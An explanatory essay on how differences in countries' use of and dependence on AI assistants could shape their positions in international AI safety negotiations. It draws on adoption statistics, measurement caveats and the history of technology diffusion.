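# How uneven national adoption of AI assistants shapes international safety bargaining

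## What does it mean for a country to depend on AI assistants, and what is being negotiated?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer systems that people and organisations use for many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software and summarising medical records. Over a billion people now use one every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), though use is far higher in some countries than in others. Governments and researchers are discussing international agreements to make advanced AI safer. Most countries that might sign are customers of the technology and have no leading developer of their own. How heavily they use AI assistants could affect their bargaining power, tolerance for risk and stake in an agreement.

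An assistant is the product a user sees. It runs on a model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers (its weights) that a developer has tuned by training the program on huge amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can stop being a frontier model without getting worse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

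A hospital in Lisbon that uses a closed model doesn't hold the model's weights. It sends questions over the internet to a data centre, which runs the model and returns the answers, and this access can end. If the hospital instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer can't revoke access, but the hospital needs enough hardware to run the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights). At one byte per parameter, that is 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds in memory. Having a copy of this year's model also doesn't give anyone a right to next year's.

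Very few countries build such systems. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable AI models produced by institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. The United States also had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of the notable models, so the seller is usually a company, and its government can give it orders. The buyers include many middle powers, meaning countries such as Germany, Japan or Brazil that have advanced or large economies but host no frontier developer.

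### Use, dependence and control

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". The degree of dependence is hard to judge. A country's people can use assistants heavily without needing them, and whether a country needs them is a separate question from whether it can keep them running.

Two invented countries, Arland and Belmark, buy access to AI assistants from the same American company. In each, 40 per cent of adults use an assistant every month, so a survey of users would put them level, but Belmark is more dependent. Arlanders use assistants mostly for homework. Belmark's tax office uses one to check returns, its hospitals use one to sort referrals and write discharge letters, and both have let go many of the staff who used to do this by hand. If access stopped for a month, Arland's pupils would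 have to do their homework without help, while Belmark would be unable to pay tax refunds and patients well enough to go home would be kept in hospital waiting for paperwork.

Such a survey measures use. Adoption is broader, covering both how many people or organisations use assistants and how intensively they use them. Belmark is well ahead in intensity. The United Nations panel similarly distinguishes access, meaning who could use AI, from adoption, a term it uses only for the work of building AI into an organisation's routines and decisions. That work takes skills, good data and a willingness to change how the organisation runs, and many organisations with access never do it.

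Dependence is how much a country would lose if its access to AI assistants ended or worsened. It tends to rise with adoption, but doesn't always. A law firm that uses an assistant all day but could switch suppliers over a weekend depends on it less than a clinic that uses one for an hour a day but has no other way to get its scans read.

Control is the power to switch an assistant off or change the terms on which it runs. Arland and Belmark have equally little of it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government can order a model withdrawn from customers who reach it through a commercial service, with no notice and usually no remedy in the contract, as American officials showed in June 2026. Whoever runs a model also sets its price, its safeguards and which languages it handles well. The United Nations panel warns that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access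 to AI but still lose practical control over its standards, its safeguards and how well it suits local conditions.

If Belmark moved its tax office to an open-weight model on government servers, it would depend on AI as heavily as before, but no foreign company could stop the service. Woodward and Rogoyski think this kind of independence is realistic for many states, which can decide where models run, which data the models see and under what rules. Training frontier models at the leaders' pace is less realistic, because the cost of keeping up grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year.

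### Sensitivity and vulnerability

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) divides dependence into a short-run part, sensitivity, and a long-run part, vulnerability. Sensitivity is the loss a country suffers when supply is disrupted, before it can adjust. Vulnerability is the loss that remains after the country has turned to the best alternatives it can find. A tax office is sensitive if it cannot pay refunds on the morning its AI assistant stops working, and vulnerable if it still cannot pay them a year later, after trying every substitute.

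Keohane and Nye used oil as their illustration. Two countries that import the same share of their oil look equally exposed to a price rise, but a country with no domestic sources is far more vulnerable than one that can switch to them at moderate cost.

Some made-up figures show how much sensitivity and vulnerability can differ. Suppose the assistant is worth $100 million a month to Belmark's public services. On the day access ends, Belmark starts losing $100 million a month, which is its sensitivity. Three months later, its engineers have an open-weight model running that does 80 per cent of the job and costs an extra $5 million a month in hardware. Belmark's remaining loss is 100 − 80 + 5, or $25 million a month, which is its vulnerability. If the substitute did only 30 per cent of the job, that figure would be $75 million. Belmark's own use of AI is the same in both cases, so the difference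 comes entirely from the quality of the next-best model, which Belmark does not decide.

That quality can also change. Many governments see Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict later generations, leaving governments with only the Chinese models they had already downloaded, which quickly become outdated.

"Control" and "vulnerability" have other meanings in writing on AI safety. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, defines control in its glossary as the ability to influence how a system behaves, including the ability to halt it, and a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A country whose assistants are well behaved and well secured can still be vulnerable in Keohane and Nye's sense.

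### Five kinds of safety agreement

A safety agreement is any commitment between states meant to lower the risks of advanced AI. Those risks include criminals using models to break into computer networks, novices getting help with biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI systems. Proposals range from sharing information to halting the training of new models, and they differ considerably in whom they would bind.

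1. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or somebody misused it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists what states might agree on: common fields for describing the harm and the systems involved, the sharing of near misses, and emergency contacts across borders with deadlines for a response. Such an agreement would bind developers and also the organisations that put assistants to work, so Belmark's hospitals would have forms to fill in.

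2. Outside testing puts a model in front of examiners who do not work for its developer. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which every model above a certain size faces audits, with a network of national AI safety institutes empowered to pause its development. This would bind the few companies that train such models. The tests are still immature: Britain's institute, which runs them, has said that they cannot certify a system as safe.

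3. Limits on deployment restrict the release of a finished model to users. In many of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, test results decide whether a developer may release a model or develop it further. The duty falls on the developer, but its customers abroad would get the model later, or not at all.

4. Controls on who gets access restrict sales of AI chips, transfers of weights or use of a running model. They bind the sellers and are aimed at the buyers. American chip controls, in force since October 2022, also need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, because firms there make the chips or the equipment and materials behind them.

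5. Limits or pauses on training cap the computing power that anyone may spend on making a new model. They would bind developers and the states that host large data centres. The proposed caps vary enormously. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a ten-thousand-fold range, and some drafts would let only a joint international laboratory work above the line.

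Access controls are already policy in Washington, whereas international training caps are still drafts by researchers and campaigners. These drafts matter for what they assume about countries outside the agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) supposes that China and the members of NATO sign a cap on training. India, Japan, Brazil and all of Africa would then start as outsiders, and Finke expects the signatories to press them to join. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), efforts to stop the spread of the technology would fall mainly on states outside the agreement, starting with export controls on chips and moving on to diplomatic pressure and sanctions. A country with no frontier developer would give up almost nothing under the cap itself, but it could still face the enforcement measures.

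Open-weight models complicate most of these schemes. Nobody can take the model back, which protects the buyer but also leaves the developer unable to see how people use it or to intervene when they misuse it. The United Nations panel counts this as a safety gap between open and closed models. A middle power that downloads weights to make itself less vulnerable is therefore relying on the kind of release that a strict agreement might forbid.

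### Why adoption could pull in different directions

Heavy use of AI assistants weakens a country's bargaining position only to the extent that it makes the country vulnerable to a cut-off. A country with a good substitute can use assistants everywhere and still refuse a bad deal. Heavy users are also large customers, so a developer that needs their money has its own reasons to keep supplying them.

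Belmark's tolerance for risk is harder to predict. People there see the benefits of assistants every day and would notice the loss if a rule delayed better ones, which might make the government more willing to accept some danger. But Belmark's hospitals would also be among the first harmed by a faulty model, and its officials would know more than Arland's about how these systems fail.

A country's stake in an agreement depends on what the agreement does. A cap on training would leave today's assistants running, so Belmark's tax office would lose nothing at first, only the improvements it had hoped for later. Finke expects some of those improvements to arrive anyway, since better data and methods can raise a model's abilities without more computing power. Dependence is defined by what a country would lose if its assistants were cut off, so even a heavily dependent country might find a training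 cap easy to bear. Access controls, by contrast, can take away what a country already uses.

Even a country that makes little use of AI assistants has a stake in their safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers the idea that safety resembles a stable climate, in that nobody can be shut out of the benefit and one country's share leaves no less for the rest. If tests stop a model from helping thieves to rob banks, Arland's banks are safer whether or not Arland signed an agreement. Arland therefore has a reason to want an agreement and a reason to let others pay for it. It may need the protection more than Belmark does, because the United Nations panel judges that poorer countries, where adoption lags, are disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because they have fewer means to withstand it. The panel also cites a United Nations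 count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

These arguments describe governments' incentives, not their observed behavior, but they show why a single ranking of countries by adoption could mislead. Belmark might want safer models more than any other country does, fear a pause, and have little power to press its supplier on either point. Arland could leave the talks without disrupting its schools, but its banks would still be exposed to any risks the other countries failed to address.

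## How unevenly do countries use AI assistants?

Most statistics on AI assistants count users, so on their own they could not distinguish Arland from Belmark. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) offers the widest comparison. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each of 147 economies who have used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. In the first quarter of 2026, the share was 17.8 per cent worldwide, 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States. It was 27.5 per cent in the Global North, roughly the rich industrial countries, and 15.4 per cent in the Global South.

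In September 2026, Microsoft released AI adoption figures for the second quarter. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives most of them, and a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), adds figures for the United States, South Korea and Japan.

| Economy | First quarter 2026 (%) | Second quarter 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 63.4 | 64.3 |
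| Ireland | 48.4 | 49.9 |
| France | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| United Kingdom | 42.2 | 43.7 |
| South Korea | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| Japan | 22.5 | 24.7 |
| Thailand | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| Global North | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| World | 17.8 | 18.8 |

(For the Emirates, 凤凰网 repeats the first-quarter figure of 70.1 per cent, so the 73.3 in RYT9 is probably the updated one.)

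The United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st for use, according to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Use does not simply follow wealth either. South Africa, where use stood at 23.1 per cent in the first quarter, ranked 46th, two places above Japan, according to IT-Online.

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. The ratio barely changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use these tools at the start and 1.78 times as likely at the end. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups, which added more percentage points in the North because use there was already higher.

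Much of the gap comes from differences in internet access, which Microsoft puts at 90.1 per cent in the North and 65.7 per cent in the South. Dividing use by access suggests that, very roughly, 31 per cent of Northern internet users and 23 per cent of Southern ones use AI, a ratio of 1.3. Microsoft's estimates of use already rely on internet access, so this is not an independent finding. But it is consistent with other research. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports "substantial latent demand" among people in poorer countries who already have a connection.

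Language explains some of the remaining differences between countries. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for a model to learn from. In South Korea, use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than its predecessors. A country's adoption therefore depends partly on its foreign suppliers' decisions.

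### How Microsoft makes its estimates

Microsoft estimates AI use from activity logs rather than surveys. Its software on Windows desktops and tablets records whether a user visited any of 19 AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the company then scales the count up to the whole country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists adjustments for how common desktops and tablets are in the country, how much of its internet use happens on phones, and how many users share data with Microsoft. People with less than 90 minutes of tracked activity of any kind in a month are excluded. Anyone else who opened one of the 19 tools even once in the period counts as a user, so the estimate doesn't distinguish occasional use from heavy use.

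The scaling matters most in countries where people go online mainly by phone. Microsoft observes only the people there who have a Windows machine, a small and probably unusual minority, and estimates everyone else's use from theirs. It assigns a regional average to countries with too little data even for that, so two neighbouring countries can have the same figure although neither has been measured.

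Coverage is also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The 19 tools include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, which is among the most popular in China. Any estimate for China is therefore likely to be too low.

For judging dependence, the most damaging omission is AI built into other software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the measure covers only websites and apps, not AI features in office programs and company systems. If clerks in Belmark's tax office used a model inside their case-management software but never opened a chatbot, Microsoft would record no AI use there, though it would count a pupil in Arland who tried ChatGPT once as a full user.

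A rough check suggests that the world total is somewhat low. There are about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, and 18.8 per cent of them is about one billion. The United Nations panel puts weekly users alone at over a billion. The number of people who tried an assistant at any time in three months should be well above that, even allowing for weekly users under 15 or over 64.

Estimates for individual countries can be much further out. Microsoft put Denmark at 28.7 per cent and Italy at 27.8 per cent for the second half of 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, asked people aged 16 to 74 in 2025 whether they had used generative AI in the previous three months. About 48 per cent of Danes said they had, the highest share in the Union, compared with about 20 per cent of Italians, the second lowest. People surveyed may forget using a tool or not recognise it as AI, but it's hard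 to see how that could produce a 28-point gap if use in the two countries were nearly equal. A survey sample also doesn't depend on which computers people own. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Microsoft's data alone may introduce bias. The Danish estimate looks biased, though neither set of figures shows why.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* instead compares countries by traffic to chatbot websites, using data from the analytics company Similarweb. This measure doesn't rely on Microsoft's own users, but it still misses the tax office, because the clerks there don't visit chatbot websites.

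### Anthropic's index

Microsoft counts people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, counts how much they use it, though only for its own product. Its AI Usage Index is a simple ratio, which Anthropic (2026) defines as

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age population.

An index of 1 means that a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. Denmark's index was 2.1 in November 2025, about twice the expected use.

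The United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of Claude use in the release that Anthropic published in September 2025. The population total leaves out countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, such as China, so the United States has about 6 per cent of the working-age people counted. Its index is therefore 21.6 ÷ 6, or 3.6. If the total included the missing countries, the American share of population would fall to about 4 per cent and the index would rise above 5, even though Americans would be using Claude no more than before. The index is therefore better for comparing countries with each other than for comparing any one of them with the whole world.

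In the full version of its September release, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, Canada 2.9, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. This means Singapore used 23 times as much Claude per working-age person as Nigeria.

Income strongly predicts a country's place in the index. In the same release, a country with 1 per cent higher income per head had, on average, a 0.7 per cent higher index. If that relationship held at all income levels, a country twice as rich as another would use 2<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 1.6, times as much Claude per person, and a country ten times as rich would use about five times as much. This is a correlation, and countries vary a good deal around it. Rich countries also have better internet connections and more office work, and the index can't be used to tell which of these factors matters most. In Anthropic's January 2026 release, the link with income was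 still strong and there was no sign that low-use countries were catching up.

Anthropic's March 2026 release, based on a one-week sample of Claude conversations from February, points to slightly more concentration. PPC Land reports that the 20 countries with the highest use per head accounted for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent three months earlier. The change covers a short period and only one product, so it may not be meaningful.

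Anthropic's index and Microsoft's ranking have different leaders, although Singapore comes second on both. The United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking by a wide margin but was not in Anthropic's top five in September 2025. Israel was first on Anthropic's index but 13th in Microsoft's early 2026 ranking. Part of the difference reflects Claude's particular appeal to programmers, who are a large part of Israel's economy. Part of it may reflect how heavily people use AI, because a country where half the population occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe can rank lower on Anthropic's index than one where a tenth of the population works with it all day.

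India shows why it matters for bargaining whether we use totals or averages. Its average use is low, with an index of 0.27, but its total Claude use was second only to that of the United States. A developer deciding which foreign market would be most damaging to lose would look at the total. Someone estimating how well Indian offices would cope without Claude would look at the average, though even that would be a poor guide.

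Anthropic also sorts conversations by purpose, which better reflects the difference between Arland and Belmark. Coursework takes its largest share of use in the countries with the lowest income per head, as it does in Arland. But in the September data, people in low-use countries were more likely to hand Claude a whole task, while people in high-use countries tended to work through it with Claude. Anthropic isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that early adopters are more comfortable delegating. If so, a country with few users might still have a handful of firms that rely heavily on the technology, and a national average would hide them.

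### Firms, governments and automated use

Losing access would presumably hurt more where organisations have built assistants into their work, so business surveys should be a better guide to dependence than counts of individual users. Eurostat found that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used some kind of AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was highest in Denmark, at 42 per cent, and lowest in Romania, at 5.2 per cent. Italy was at about 16 per cent and Poland at 8.4 per cent. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was also about 20 per cent.

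Microsoft puts AI use in the first quarter of 2026 at 31.0 per cent of working-age people in Poland and 31.2 per cent in Denmark. By Eurostat's count, however, Danish firms are five times as likely as Polish ones to use AI. If a supplier cut off both countries, we would expect similar trouble in each based on Microsoft's figures, but far more in Denmark based on Eurostat's.

Eurostat's definition is broad, however. It includes image recognition and other older techniques, so a Danish factory with cameras that detect faulty parts counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used an assistant. Eurostat also counts a firm the same way whether it uses AI for a single newsletter or for all its customer service.

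Small changes in a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share saying yes rose from roughly 10 per cent to roughly 17. The increase reflected the broader question rather than a sudden change in how firms worked. Comparing either figure with Eurostat's can't establish that Europe is ahead, because the American survey includes firms with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat excludes.

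Surveys from companies that sell AI produce much higher numbers. *Ireland leads Europe in AI adoption* (Kitson, 2026) reports a study by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, which found that 65 per cent of Irish companies use AI, against 64 per cent in Britain and 54 per cent in Europe as a whole. The European figure is more than two and a half times Eurostat's for the previous year. Adoption is growing quickly, but Eurostat's figure rose by only 6.5 percentage points in the year to 2025, so most of the gap must come from differences in the companies surveyed and the questions used.

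Estimates of AI use in Ireland vary widely depending on what they measure. According to Amazon, two-thirds of Irish companies use AI. According to Microsoft, half of working-age people do. The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026) reports that about a third of workers use AI in their jobs and that almost half of those, or roughly one worker in six, use it every day. This last figure is the smallest of the four, but the most useful for judging how a cut-off would affect Irish workplaces.

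Government use is even harder to compare. American federal agencies publish lists of the AI systems they use, and the 2024 lists had more than 1,700 entries. But an assistant that helps draft emails counts as one entry, as does a system that screens benefit claims. The number of entries reflects how many projects agencies have started, or how carefully they report them, but is a poor measure of what would stop working without those systems. A country that kept no such list could depend on AI far more than the United States does.

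The most telling kind of use may be by businesses that connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (API) and pay by the amount of text processed. A hospital's records system, for example, might send each doctor's notes to the model and file the discharge letter that comes back, hundreds of times a day, without anyone typing a question. In Anthropic's September 2025 sample, 77 per cent of API use involved handing tasks over to the model, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. Office and administrative work rose by three percentage points between August and November, to 13 per cent of the API sample.

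This is much closer to what Belmark's hospitals do, but Anthropic's country breakdowns cover only the app. Its API sample also includes only customers who buy from Anthropic directly, and many large organisations get Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic could presumably publish API use by country, at least for the customers it bills itself. That would probably be a better indicator of dependence than anything now available.

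### Where people use Chinese models

A country that relies on DeepSeek has little to fear from a US government order, but it might be vulnerable to a Chinese one. Microsoft (2026) estimated in January that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the chatbot market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. It also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. DeepSeek is popular in these places partly because its chatbot is free, and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba. Misra and colleagues found that use jumped in early 2025, when DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, so some of its users may not have had an assistant before.

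These percentages need more caution than most. Microsoft's coverage is weakest in Russia, Iran and parts of China, which are among the places where Chinese assistants matter most. The percentages are also shares of national markets that vary greatly in size. Cuba has few users, so a half share there doesn't make the country dependent on China for AI in any serious sense.

The use of open-weight models is a larger unknown. Suppose a bank in Jakarta downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and runs it on its own servers. Its staff visit no chatbot website, so neither Microsoft nor Alibaba sees their use. Download counts are a weak substitute, because one copy may serve a million customers and another may sit unused on a disk. A ministry would have to survey its country's firms to learn how many could fall back on such a model.

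### The missing measure

A true measure of dependence would be an estimate of loss, like the $100 million a month in Belmark's made-up accounts. No public dataset gives one for any country. That would require knowing which tasks an organisation has handed to an assistant, whether its staff could still do them by hand, and how well the next-best model would do them. Anthropic's releases partly cover the first, since they classify conversations by task and estimate how often Claude succeeds. The January 2026 release also includes Claude's estimates, based on the conversations, of whether the user could have done the task without AI. An estimate about one user doesn't show whether a whole tax office could do its work by hand, and data on Claude alone can't show how well a substitute would do.

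Statistical offices could collect some of this cheaply. Eurostat already asks about AI use every year, and it could also ask firms that use AI how long they could operate normally without it. Managers would probably guess badly, since most have never had to work without it. A more reliable method would be to switch the assistant off in a few tax offices for a day and record which work stops. This would indicate sensitivity. Measuring vulnerability would require the offices to work for months with whatever substitute they could find, which few ministers would allow.

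## Do gaps in adoption usually close?

New technologies have reached poor countries faster and faster, but poor countries have mostly not come to use them as heavily as rich ones do. This matters for a safety treaty because it can stay in force for decades. If Arland's hospitals and tax office will rely on AI assistants as heavily as Belmark's within five years, negotiators could reasonably treat the two countries alike. If Arland is still well behind in 2050, the two governments may want different things from the treaty for as long as it lasts.

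Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster. In the paper's 2008 draft, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend was about the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

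Records rarely go back to the day a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use climbs steeply at first and then levels off, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent arrival. By this method, steam and motor ships reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. About a third of the estimates were implausible or too imprecise to use. Comin and Hobijn suspect that gaps in the data make the lags of poor countries look shorter than they were.

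How quickly a country adopts new technologies, relative to others, can change. Japan adopted steamships late, but it adopted twentieth-century technologies about as quickly as the United States. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong sped up similarly with technologies invented after 1950. Latin American countries, by contrast, went from faster than average to slower.

### Arrival and intensity

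*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) splits adoption into two parts. The arrival lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Intensity is how much the country uses the technology after it arrives, adjusted for the size of the country's economy.

Suppose Arland and Belmark each adopt two machines, one invented in 1850 and the other in 1980.

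| | 1850 machine | 1980 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival lag in Belmark | 10 years | 2 years |
| Arrival lag in Arland | 30 years | 5 years |
| Belmark's eventual use, per $1 million of output | 10 machines | 10 machines |
| Arland's eventual use, per $1 million of output | 5 machines | 3 machines |

Arland got the first machine 20 years after Belmark and the second only three years after, so the gap in arrival has nearly closed. But the gap in intensity of use widened, because Arland ended up using the first machine half as intensively as Belmark and the second less than a third as intensively. Arland can make up for a late arrival with time, but time alone won't make it use the machines more intensively.

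Comin and Mestieri found this pattern in data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. Arrival lags fell everywhere, and faster outside the West. Intensity outside the West averaged 47 per cent of the Western level, and it fell by about 0.5 per cent for each year later that a technology appeared, or roughly 40 per cent over a century. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of the increase in this gap. Arrival lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity in the twentieth.

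The intensity figure is a model estimate that combines everything that holds use down, from taxes to bad roads, so a government can't use it to work out which of these to fix.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries converge by about 4 per cent a year within a typical technology, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. This and the earlier finding can both hold, because latecomers catch up in a given technology for a while, then settle at their own lower level, and by then a newer technology has opened another gap. They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next.

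More recent evidence is more hopeful, though weaker than it looks. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies, including three generations of mobile network. Fink and his colleagues estimate that developing economies used 2G at 110 per cent of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98 per cent and 4G at 135 per cent, and they suggest that digital technologies may narrow the old gap. However, these figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, even those without a phone. The 2G result also uses only 23 of the 110 countries with data, because the other estimates failed the quality checks.

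The same method gives about 50 per cent for personal computers and 44 per cent for the internet. These figures are probably better guides to AI assistants, because they measure something closer to use than to coverage.

### What factories did with electricity

The economic historian Paul David used the electric motor to explain why a technology can be present for decades before it changes much. In older factories, a steam engine or waterwheel turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attributed the delay largely to cost. Replacing factories that still worked wasn't profitable, and electricity from power companies didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

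In the 1920s, firms built new factories where each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, the buildings could be light and only one storey high, and managers could place machines in the order the work moved. They could also rearrange one department without stopping the rest. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by more than 5 per cent a year in the 1920s, after about three decades of growth below 1 per cent a year.

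David and Wright attribute only part of the gains to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. These changes gave employers new reasons to reorganise work in the ways electricity had just made possible. A country that bought the same motors under other conditions might have gained much less.

The redesign probably also made factories more dependent on electricity. A factory that had kept its old shafts could, in principle, go back to steam, but that was no longer possible once every machine had its own motor and the shafts were gone. If AI assistants follow the same course, the largest productivity gains and the greatest dependence will come together, some years after most people have tried a chatbot.

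### Ding's theory of national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the same slow process determines which countries become great powers. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, which most of an economy can use and which keep improving. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow’s Electricity* (2024), the countries that rise are those that spread such a technology across many sectors. Ding is arguing against the older view that they rise by dominating a few leading industries.

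Ding's main cases cover three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanisation spread through its economy. In the second, Germany was known for its chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts, and by using basic chemical processes in many industries. In the third, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

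Ding attributes these differences to skills. A country needs many engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary businesses, which a few brilliant inventors can't do. Britain taught such skills through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later taught them through computer science degrees. Ding also compares software engineering training with the spread of computers across a larger group of countries.

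*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains four reviews, which raise several objections, and a reply from Ding. Kang argues that Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because its population was so much smaller. Ding answers that the challenge was real because Japan's economy reached 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s. That is a fair answer about size, but it doesn't rule out Kang's other explanation, that Japanese governments failed to make economic reforms. With so few great powers and only three industrial revolutions to study, it is hard to separate the effect of the spread of computers from the effects of other differences between the two countries.

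Wei and Solingen raise a more damaging objection. They ask how we can tell in advance which training institutions will work. If we can recognise good institutions only by the fact that the technology spread, the theory can explain any outcome. Ding concedes that he doesn't specify the exact form these institutions should take, but says their function has consistently been to widen the supply of relevant engineering skill.

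Wei and Solingen also think that Ding's focus on domestic institutions may give too little weight to dependence on other countries, and they ask whether reliance on foreign platforms could create bottlenecks. For middle powers, this is the largest gap in the theory. If Belmark spreads a foreign company's assistant through its whole economy, it may grow faster, as Ding would predict, but that company's government will also be able to threaten Belmark's access to the assistant.

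### First use and deep use of AI

First use of AI assistants has spread very fast. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70 per cent of the traffic to generative AI at launch, but only about 25 per cent a month later. Anthropic reports that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. People could use AI by typing or speaking on devices and connections they already had, which helped it spread. Customers of a closed model can also get a new version on the day of its release, wherever the developer offers it, so new versions reach many countries with almost no delay.

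Deep use may take much longer. Anthropic found signs that firms must gather the right information for a model to do complex tasks, which may mean costly work on their data and organisation. A hospital with records in incompatible systems can buy an assistant in an afternoon but may need years to put the records in order. Until then, it may miss much of the benefit, like the factory that attached a motor to its old shafts.

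A serious argument holds that AI will break the pattern. Anthropic credits the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might speed up its own spread by doing the work that skilled people did for earlier technologies. If an assistant can merge the hospital's five record systems, the shortage of engineers Ding describes matters less. But people still have to decide who may see the records, who answers for mistakes and which jobs change, and those decisions could remain slow even if the software became nearly free.

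The ratio between Northern and Southern use of AI barely moved in the year to mid-2026, which fits a lasting gap. But gaps in earlier technologies took decades to close or widen, so one year of figures is too little to show whether this one will close.

### The best time to negotiate

A country that negotiates before it depends on AI assistants has more freedom. It can accept a rule that delays new models without disrupting any service. It can also tell its hospitals to keep a substitute for the assistants ready while they still have the staff to run one. Belmark would have to hire those people back. Its firms and public bodies would also have good reason to lobby against any rule that put their assistants at risk, and those that had reorganised most around the assistants would lobby hardest.

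David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that a new technology is easy to change, but that nobody can yet foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

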